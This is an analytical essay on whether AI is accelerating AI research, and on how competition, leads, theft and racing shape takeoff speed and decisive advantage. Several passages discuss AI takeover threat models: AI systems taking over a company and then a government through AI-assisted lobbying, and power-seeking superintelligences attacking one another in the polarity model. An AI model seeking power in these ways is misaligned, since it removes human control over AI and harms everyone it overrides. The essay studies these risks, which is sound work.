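AI that is better at research matters for an intelligence explosion only if it speeds up AI progress, and the speed of that progress has become hard to measure. Progress is often measured by the length of the software tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a person. Anthropic reports that this length now doubles every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. But the tests contain few tasks long enough to measure the newest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Such a wide interval makes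 it hard to tell whether the next model continues the trend or breaks it.

AI progress can also speed up without AI contributing to the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April 2026, and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have produced that acceleration on their own by finding a better way to train models.

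METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure both how fast AI is progressing and why. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

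The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case part of the acceleration would be measurement error. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

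Much of the case for acceleration depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after, would explain the public models' scores. The internal models' scores have kept rising at the faster rate, which makes that explanation much less plausible.

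Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the redactions cover METR's reasons for believing that AI is the main cause of the faster progress. The public therefore has fairly good evidence that progress is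 faster, but must rely largely on METR's judgment that there is a feedback loop. That judgment deserves considerable weight, and METR took no payment from Anthropic, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public. Its August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company conceded in the confidential version that the speed-up might be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as an early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold, but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

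### Why doubled progress needs much faster researchers

If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, points out that progress comes from larger training runs as well as better software, and AI researchers directly speed up only the software. If each normally contributes half of the progress and compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If software normally contributes two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

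Software progress in turn depends on compute for experiments as well as on labour. If the two matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers must get four to nine times as much done for software to improve two to three times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra thinks the required speed-up may be about tenfold after some months of faster progress. That would be like giving every researcher ten days to work for each day that passes outside the company, which is different from having ten times as many researchers.

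Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up from internal models, which fits the calculation surprisingly well. This agreement is only modest support, because such surveys have a poor record and the calculation depends heavily on its weights. If labour counted for two thirds of software research instead of half, the range of four to nine would fall to about three to five.

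### The economics of recursive self-improvement

AI can make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely, and Cunningham and colleagues try to establish which is happening. In their core loop, more research effort makes training more efficient, more efficient training produces more capable AI, and more capable AI adds to the research effort. Each of these three links has an elasticity. If the product of the three elasticities is greater than 1, progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs.

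The elasticity for research is r in the growth equation. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because training efficiency has roughly tripled each year while developers' staff and compute for experiments have also roughly tripled. They convert efficiency to capability using the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a tripling of efficiency corresponds to about 7 points.

Nobody has properly measured how much gains in AI capability increase research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large the increase would have to be to keep the loop going at the same rate. If efficiency triples, AI's capability score rises by 7 points. Those 7 points would then have to triple research effort, which is about 15 percent per point on the paper's logarithmic scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent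 more productive.

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. If AI went from no help to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, each point corresponds to a compounded gain of about 9 percent. By this estimate, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain its own acceleration.

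The 9 percent figure is probably too high as an average for the period, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and human work is only one part of research. But the latest points probably add more than the earlier ones, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. A twelvefold gain over the same 16 points would be between 15 and 16 percent per point, which is at the threshold. However, the internal models behind that report are presumably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would lower the average.

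The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate, because training efficiency may be improving much faster than threefold a year. The table shows how the required gain changes with that rate, assuming research effort still triples each year.

| Yearly improvement in training efficiency | Elasticity for research | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6.3-fold (doubling every 4.5 months) | 1.7 | 9% |
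| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The middle row uses the rate that Chan and colleagues cite, and its threshold equals Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the current gain. The tenfold rate, one of several estimates listed in their paper, would already put the loop above the threshold. However, OpenAI's 100-fold increase in compute for coding AI suggests that research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. METR describes the calibration as very loose and a first draft, so it is better evidence that the loop is near the threshold than that it is below it.

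Passing the threshold might still produce only a temporary burst of progress. Suppose half the compute in a training run goes to a process that AI can improve, and half to one that it can't. Even if AI reduced the first half to zero, training would become only twice as efficient, and the second half would prevent further gains. Some improvements also have a ceiling. Code that already gets 50 percent of a chip's possible performance can at most double it.

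An acceleration might also be limited to the narrow skills that feed back into AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of acceleration to come first, in fields such as software and mathematics where a computer can check the answers. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where a narrow acceleration would appear, so the doubling it found may not extend to messier work.

### When AI might do all of the research

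METR's report made several forecasters expect full automation much sooner. Five days later, the AI Futures Project published their new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them gave the superhuman AI researcher only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

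If AI accounts for 80 percent of a near-doubling, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even with its most aggressive settings, the group's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November 2026. When Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the speed-ups that staff report, they got a date of mid-2028 for the superhuman AI researcher. Extrapolating Anthropic's ratings of how much work AI leads gave late 2027. When they kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7-fold effect, the median was February 2027.

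The methods give fairly similar results, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they rely heavily on data from one company. Keeping only the runs that match a surprising observation also assumes that the model is basically right and that the world is on one of its faster paths. The surprise might instead mean that the model is wrong, and the group hasn't settled on an explanation. Much depends on which value in METR's range is correct. At 1.3 times the old rate, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.24 times, within the 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

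Christiano, who argued in 2018 for a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also shortened his forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid advance in mathematics. That advance is good evidence that AI can go from mediocre to outstanding quickly, but it is less clear that the same will happen in every field, because Cunningham and colleagues would expect a narrow acceleration in areas such as mathematics.

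Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), which Patel hosted after METR's report, Ege Erdil gave a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work by Erdil for the argument that a lack of good data could hold AI back. They add that AI's own improvements to algorithms may run out quickly, and that the economy may not grow fast enough to keep funding larger investments.

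If the period of intermediate AI began in 2025, the AI Futures Project's forecast implies that it will last two or three years, while Erdil's median implies about fifteen. But Erdil also thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it will end within about four years.

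## How splitting research among rivals changes its speed and the leader's margin

Several leading developers and a larger number of followers each own part of the hardware used for AI research and keep some of their results to themselves. The growth calculations so far treat this research as a single project that owns all the hardware and has access to every discovery. Dividing the research among rivals changes both how fast AI improves overall and how far the leader gets ahead. These effects are separate, so the field can speed up while the leader's margin shrinks.

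### The cost of divided compute

In the growth equation, progress depends on research labour raised to the power λ. Once AI does all the research, labour is compute multiplied by software efficiency, as Ord sets out, so compute is also raised to the power λ. A developer with a quarter of the compute therefore improves its software at 0.25^λ times the rate of an undivided project with equally good software.

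Suppose four developers each have a quarter of the compute and share nothing. If λ is 0.7, each works at about 38 percent of the rate of a single developer with all the compute, so every level of software quality takes 2.6 times as long to reach. If λ is 1.4, the rate falls to 14 percent and every level takes 7 times as long. The table shows the delay for other shares.

| Developer's share of the compute | Delay if λ = 0.7 | Delay if λ = 1 | Delay if λ = 1.4 |
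|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 times as long | 2 times | 2.6 times |
| 25% | 2.6 times | 4 times | 7 times |
| 10% | 5 times | 10 times | 25 times |

This is only an illustration, which assumes that total compute is fixed, that AI does all the research, and that each developer has to discover everything for itself. It also ignores the size of experiments. If progress depends on very large training runs, dividing the compute slows progress more than the table suggests, because none of the four developers could run one as large as the merged project could.

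Dividing the compute slows the loop but doesn't change whether it accelerates, because that depends on λ and β, which stay the same. In the 17-month example, each doubling would still take 76 percent as long as the one before, but the first would take longer.

The 17-month timetable starts from today's pace, which several competing developers already produce between them, so it would be wrong to multiply it by seven. The calculation is more useful in reverse, as a rough upper limit on what they could gain by merging. With λ at 1 and the same returns to research, nine doublings take 21 months at today's starting pace, and merging four equal and completely secretive developers would cut this to about five months. Real developers would gain less because they already learn a lot from each other, and the time needed to train models would probably prevent progress that fast.

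### What rivalry adds

Rivalry also increases the total amount of compute. Capital spending by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). They spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and if the trend continues they will spend $770 billion that year and more than $1 trillion in 2027. A fourfold increase in research compute caused entirely by rivalry would exactly offset the loss from dividing the field among four developers. The actual offset is smaller, because a monopolist would also have invested heavily in such a promising technology, and much of the hardware serves customers.

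Competition for those customers may even take compute away from research. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. A developer without rivals could turn some customers away and use the hardware for research, but one that needs revenue to keep up with competitors may not feel free to.

Rivals can also try different approaches, which avoids some of the duplicated work in a single large project. With λ at 0.7, if the four developers never duplicated one another's work, together they would discover 4 × 0.38, or about 1.5 times, what the undivided project would. Each developer would match the undivided project's pace by using about 55 percent of what the other three discovered.

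That calculation is generous to rivalry, because real rivals often work on the same ideas, and a single large project could set up four independent teams of its own. If λ were 1.4, the four developers would progress at only 57 percent of the undivided rate even if they shared everything and duplicated nothing. The case for rivalry therefore depends on how different the developers' approaches are and how quickly their results spread.

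The leader's methods can reach rivals even without publication, hiring or theft. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on whether AI will leave one agent in control, points out that researchers who know that something works may need less time to figure out how than the leader needs to explore something completely new. And if a developer keeps its methods secret but rents out an AI that is the best AI researcher in the world, a rival with enough money could use that AI to help build a competitor.

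### When the field accelerates but no developer does

Burtsev extends his reproduction number to account for this exchange. For a single developer, the number must be above 1 for the research loop to amplify its own improvements. For several developers, he uses a matrix, a table with a row and a column for each developer. The diagonal entries give the strength of each developer's own loop, and the other entries give how much an improvement at one developer adds to later research at another. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is the factor by which improvements across the whole field eventually grow or shrink in each round. If it is above 1, the field can accelerate itself even if each developer's improvements would fade in isolation.

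Suppose two developers, A and B, each pass on 0.7 of any improvement to their own next round and 0.4 to the other's next round. If A makes an improvement of size 1, the effects in later rounds are as follows.

| Round | A | B | Both together | A without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 | 0.34 |

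The total grows by a factor of 1.1 each round (0.7 + 0.4). On its own, A would have lost two thirds of the effect by the third round. With a transfer of 0.2 instead of 0.4, the factor would be 0.9 and the total would shrink each round, so secrecy could stop an acceleration that no developer could sustain alone.

The exchange strengthens the loop only if it goes both ways. If B copies A but A learns nothing from B, the largest eigenvalue is still 0.7, and B's gains rise for a while and then fade along with A's. Followers who only imitate the leader can narrow its margin, but to strengthen the loop they would have to discover things the leader can use.

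A factor of 1.1 would not produce rapid growth either. Burtsev shows that the growth rate of an improvement can't exceed ln R/τ, where R is the reproduction number and τ is the delay before an improvement feeds back into research. With R at 1.1 and a delay of half a year, an improvement would take at least 3.6 years to double, however much money the developers spent.

Burtsev also simulated three ways of organising the field and compared them with one developer working alone. The table shows when a developer first passes the two points on the model's ability scale that stand for human-level AI and superintelligence.

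| Organisation of the field | Research effort | Feedback delay | Years to human level | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 1.0 | 0.5 years | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Closed laboratories with strong loops of their own | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange among individually weaker developers | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
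| Global competition with patchy exchange | 1.2 | 1.0 years | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.4 |

Developers under global competition reach human-level AI first because they put in 50 percent more effort than those in the open field. But those in the open field then take less time to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. If this pattern is real, extra effort mainly shortens the wait for human-level AI, and exchange between developers mainly shortens the takeoff that follows.

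The dates mean little, since Burtsev chose the parameters to show how the mechanisms work and based the underlying pace on surveys that put human-level AI around 2050. The scenarios also change the effort, the delay and the pattern of exchange together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. More seriously, the model doesn't make developers share a fixed stock of hardware. Adding a developer adds research without taking compute from anyone else, which leaves out the main drawback of splitting research. The result about collective acceleration is mathematically sound, but nobody has measured how much improvements at one real AI company speed up research at another.

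### How a constant lead becomes a widening gap

A small lead can also matter much more when progress accelerates, because the faster the technology improves, the larger the gap in capability that a six-month lead represents.

At today's pace, software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. A six-month lead is therefore one and a third doublings, which makes the leader's software about 2.5 times (2^1.33) as efficient as its rival's.

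Suppose the leader goes through the nine accelerating doublings of the 17-month example and its rival follows the same path six months later. After 17.3 months, the leader's software is 2^9, or 512, times as efficient as at the start. The rival has had only 11.3 months. Its first three doublings took 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months, or about 10.5 in total, and it is partway through a fourth, so it has completed about 3.4 doublings, a tenfold improvement. The leader is still six months ahead, but its software is now about fifty times as efficient as its rival's.

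| Leader's progress | One-month lead | Four-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth, before the acceleration | 1.2-fold gap | 1.9-fold | 2.5-fold |
| After three doublings | 1.3-fold | 2.7-fold | 4-fold |
| After six doublings | 1.8-fold | 6.4-fold | 12-fold |
| After nine doublings | 3.3-fold | 23-fold | 50-fold |

On equal hardware, a fiftyfold efficiency advantage would let the leader run fifty times as many AI researchers of the same ability. The leader could instead use it to build more capable AI. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a fiftyfold advantage adds about 25. That is roughly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released 29 months apart.

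The result depends heavily on the acceleration. With λ capped at 1 and the same returns to research, a six-month lead becomes a gap of about 21-fold after nine doublings. If λ is 0.7 and β is 1, progress slows and the same lead shrinks from 2.5-fold to about 1.2-fold. A strong feedback loop therefore greatly increases the leader's advantage even if the followers stay the same number of months behind, while a weak one reduces it. Ord lists this widening gap among the dangers of recursive self-improvement because it makes a winner-take-all contest more likely.

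All of this assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. If the two developers instead shared everything they discovered from the start of the acceleration, the leader would keep its original 2.5-fold advantage but never add to it. After nine doublings, that advantage would be a lead of only about three weeks. Real rivals will fall between these cases, with a gap of 2.5-fold to fiftyfold, depending on how much they learn from each other.

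### How large the leads are

The best public measurements compare closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. The average score gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier analysis found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so the lag had grown slightly.

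The four-month lag comes from a lenient test. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. When the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months.

Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't practise on. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. But people often run open models through outside companies that may not run them well, which could make the gap on private tests look too large.

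The gap also differs by skill. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found that open models trail by four to seven months in cyber security, down from six to ten. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months in cyber security as of October 2026, and at about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of furniture assembly. AISI treats the delay in cyber security as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before anyone can get similar abilities without safeguards.

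The leader's margin over its closest competitor is probably much smaller than the gap between open and closed models. In Epoch AI's data, the model Anthropic released in April 2026 scored 156, about the same as Google's best model from February and OpenAI's from March. OpenAI reached 159 later in April. The uncertainty in each score is about ten points, so it is hard to say who was ahead. On public evidence, the leading American companies were at most a few months apart.

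#### China's shortage of chips

Many of the best open-weight models come from China, whose developers have far less compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. The data centre is one of China's largest, but Epoch AI reported in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that it has only about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

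This shortage will probably last for several years. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much available as Huawei in 2026. It expects that ratio to fall to 11 in 2028, but expects Nvidia's computing power per unit of memory to rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Multiplying the 2028 figures suggests that Huawei would produce about one percent as much computing power as Nvidia that year. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China supplied, it would produce only about 11 percent as much. Chinese developers also use imported chips, so they have more compute than Huawei alone provides.

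A lag of four to seven months is surprisingly short for developers with so little hardware. In the growth model, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and no access to its results would take five times as long to reach each level, even with λ at 0.7. The most likely explanation is that followers learn a great deal from the leaders. Chinese developers may also be unusually efficient, or may tune their models more closely to public tests. If learning from the leaders explains most of the short lag, the gap could widen quickly once the leaders stopped releasing models for others to study.

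#### Models that nobody outside has seen

The leaders may already be withholding some of their strongest models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that their staff are debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only. Public measurements leave out unreleased models, so they can understate how far ahead the leaders are.

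Unreleased models matter especially for an intelligence explosion, because a developer can use one to build the next while competitors can't rent it, study its answers or train on them. We know much less about leads in internal models than in public ones. Two companies could both hold back strong models and remain about even, or one could be well ahead without its rivals knowing.

### From a lead to a decisive strategic advantage

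Even if all developers improve gradually, one might get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) gave this at least a 30 percent chance if the future resembled the Industrial Revolution but happened 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo noted that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, because a single ironclad steamship could have beaten many wooden ships. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage as a 30-year lead.

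Hanson objected that such a project would need to out-innovate the rest of the world. Kokotajlo answered with a model in which each project can use its own secret discoveries plus everything others have made public. In this model, the leader only needs more secrets than any single rival, even if the rest of the world makes far more discoveries in total. Its secrets also help it make further discoveries, so its advantage grows.

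The leader has to keep those secrets. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but Kokotajlo thought a company could guard its secrets better than an entire economy could. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Leaks depend largely on people and institutions, so he did not expect them to become 10 to 100 times more frequent just because research became that much faster.

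Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a serious mistake in this argument by confusing a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project is 100 ideas ahead and its rivals find 10 a month, which gives it a ten-month lead. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the same 100 ideas give it a lead of only one month.

He compares two projects that share nothing to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90 percent of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the time gap shrinks greatly. Keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would therefore be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth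 century.

This correction greatly weakens the original argument, but it doesn't refute the conclusion. A fiftyfold advantage might be decisive whether the leader is six months or six days ahead. When a commenter suggested that power depends on the lead in ideas, Kokotajlo thought a model based on that would probably be better. He also still thinks one company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough.

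Kokotajlo and Christiano turned out to agree about large countries. Christiano accepts that a major power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he doubts that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo had never imagined a company defeating the United States in battle, but he thinks one might gain control of the government from inside, through AI-assisted lobbying and activism. He thinks AI systems would probably have taken over the company itself by then.

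### Attack, defence and the polarity problem

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the future will belong to one superintelligence or several, which they call the polarity problem. In their simplest model, two AI systems of roughly human ability or above both want power. The first attacks as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it can. The first wins if

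attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how much later the second system begins its takeoff. If an attack takes 30 days to plan and carry out, a defence takes 10, and the second system is 15 days behind, the defence is ready after 25 days and both systems survive. If the lag is 60 days, the attack succeeds long before the second system is ready.

The length of the takeoff doesn't appear in this condition because it delays the attack and the defence equally. A slow takeoff therefore doesn't protect anyone by itself if the first system starts months ahead and can attack within days. For an observer who expects lags of months and attack times of days, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate at least a 92 percent chance that only one system survives. With an average lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 days and a defence time of 3 days, the chance falls to about 0.3 percent.

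The 92 percent figure illustrates how to use the model, but the two philosophers also give reasons to expect attackers to have the advantage. In cyber security, an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. This advantage may disappear if defenders invest enough to find nearly all their weaknesses. More developers would also help by shortening the lag between the first system and the next, while sudden jumps in ability would lengthen it.

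The model probably overstates the attacker's advantage when the defender is a country. It allows only one round, and an attack that comes in time always disempowers the victim permanently. It also assumes that the second system starts preparing its defence only after its own takeoff. Nuclear-armed countries can already retaliate, and human engineers can fix many weaknesses in advance. But the model also holds the first system's capability fixed during the lag. If that system improved tenfold or fiftyfold in that time, it might attack much sooner or find a way past defences that would have stopped it earlier.

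Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with several superintelligences. If each had a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single superintelligence would probably not share them, but about a tenth of a large population would. This is less reassuring if developers use similar training methods, because their systems might then share the same flaws. They also accept that constant conflict among several superintelligences could make that world worse than one with a single superintelligence.

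### Theft, copying and plateaus

A better AI does not automatically give its owner military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if we number the levels of AI progress, a level 30 AI might easily defeat a level 15 AI without being able to defeat a level 29 AI. In that case, a decisive advantage requires a large lead, which they give several reasons to think may be hard to get.

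Catching up often takes fewer resources than pushing ahead. If each further improvement requires more compute and data than the last, the leader needs more of both for its next step than a follower needs to repeat an earlier one. Followers can also use distillation, which means training their own model on the answers of a better one. These advantages would be smaller during an intelligence explosion, when each improvement helps the leader find the next and the leader may never release its best models.

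A state that tried hard enough could probably steal a leading model, even from a secretive developer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which level five can withstand the most determined operations of well-resourced states. In 2025, experts generally put AI companies at level two or three and thought that reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months.

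But a thief that stole only once would not stay level with the leader for long. With a tenth of the leader's compute and λ at 0.7, it would improve the stolen model at only a fifth of the leader's rate. Stolen models would also go out of date faster and faster. After nine accelerating doublings, a model stolen a month earlier would be about 3.3 times less efficient than the current one. To keep up, a rival would have to keep stealing or find much more hardware. Rivals might also attack the leader's data centres to erase its lead.

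A plateau would help the followers more permanently. If the leader runs out of ways to improve its software, a rival six months behind reaches the same limit about six months later, even if it steals nothing. The leader therefore has to use its software advantage before its rivals catch up.

Whether a six-month lead is long enough depends on what domination requires. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a view, based on the history of earlier technologies, that military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons. Factories take years to build and robotics has progressed slowly, so a lead of a few months might run out before the leader could produce enough drones or missiles to defeat a major power. A cyberattack, or using existing weapons to disable an opponent's nuclear forces, could take far less time.

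A decisive advantage therefore seems most plausible if the feedback loop is strong, the leader keeps its best models and methods to itself, and it can turn better software into power without first building much hardware. The leads measured in 2026 are large enough to become dangerous under those conditions, but too small to be decisive at the present pace, because four months of progress less than doubles software efficiency.

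## Whether competition makes developers race or hold back

A lead of a few months matters more when progress is about to accelerate, so rivalry gives every developer a reason to hurry. But rivals also share the danger, because an AI that escapes control could harm all of them, whoever built it. Several models of these two pressures are relevant to how long intermediate AI lasts, because developers can extend that period by putting less compute into research or by pausing.

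### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later work draws on. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

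A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe AI, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the safe AI, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. At μ = 2, the skill gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

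Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, each of the *n* teams chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if that number is above 1. Cutting a few precautions improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The cost of cutting them, a more dangerous AI, matters only if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*. With more rivals, each team therefore has less reason to be careful.

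The table gives the probability of disaster for two sets of values.

| Enmity and weight of skill | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowing how capable the teams are makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, but it can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, at *e* = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely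 beats four others.

The model explains why rivals might neglect safety, but it doesn't represent time. Each team also makes only one choice and can't respond to what the others do, and the result about knowledge depends heavily on this assumption.

### How much faster rivals go

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three companies, each of which decides how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the later part of the intermediate period, from the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts. At full speed, this interval lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Going slower gives safety research more time, but it also delays profits and may let a rival win a commercial prize.

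If one rule set the same pace for all three companies, delay would only postpone their profits, a loss Gan puts at 0.25 percent a month. Another month would then be worthwhile if it reduced the danger (measured as cumulative hazard) by more than that. A company deciding for itself counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which raises the required reduction to 0.75 percent. Delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize, which adds another 7.5 percentage points to the required reduction. The company therefore rejects a month's delay unless the month removes about 33 times as much danger as the common rule would require.

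| Who sets the pace | Share of compute for research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing companies | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
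| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

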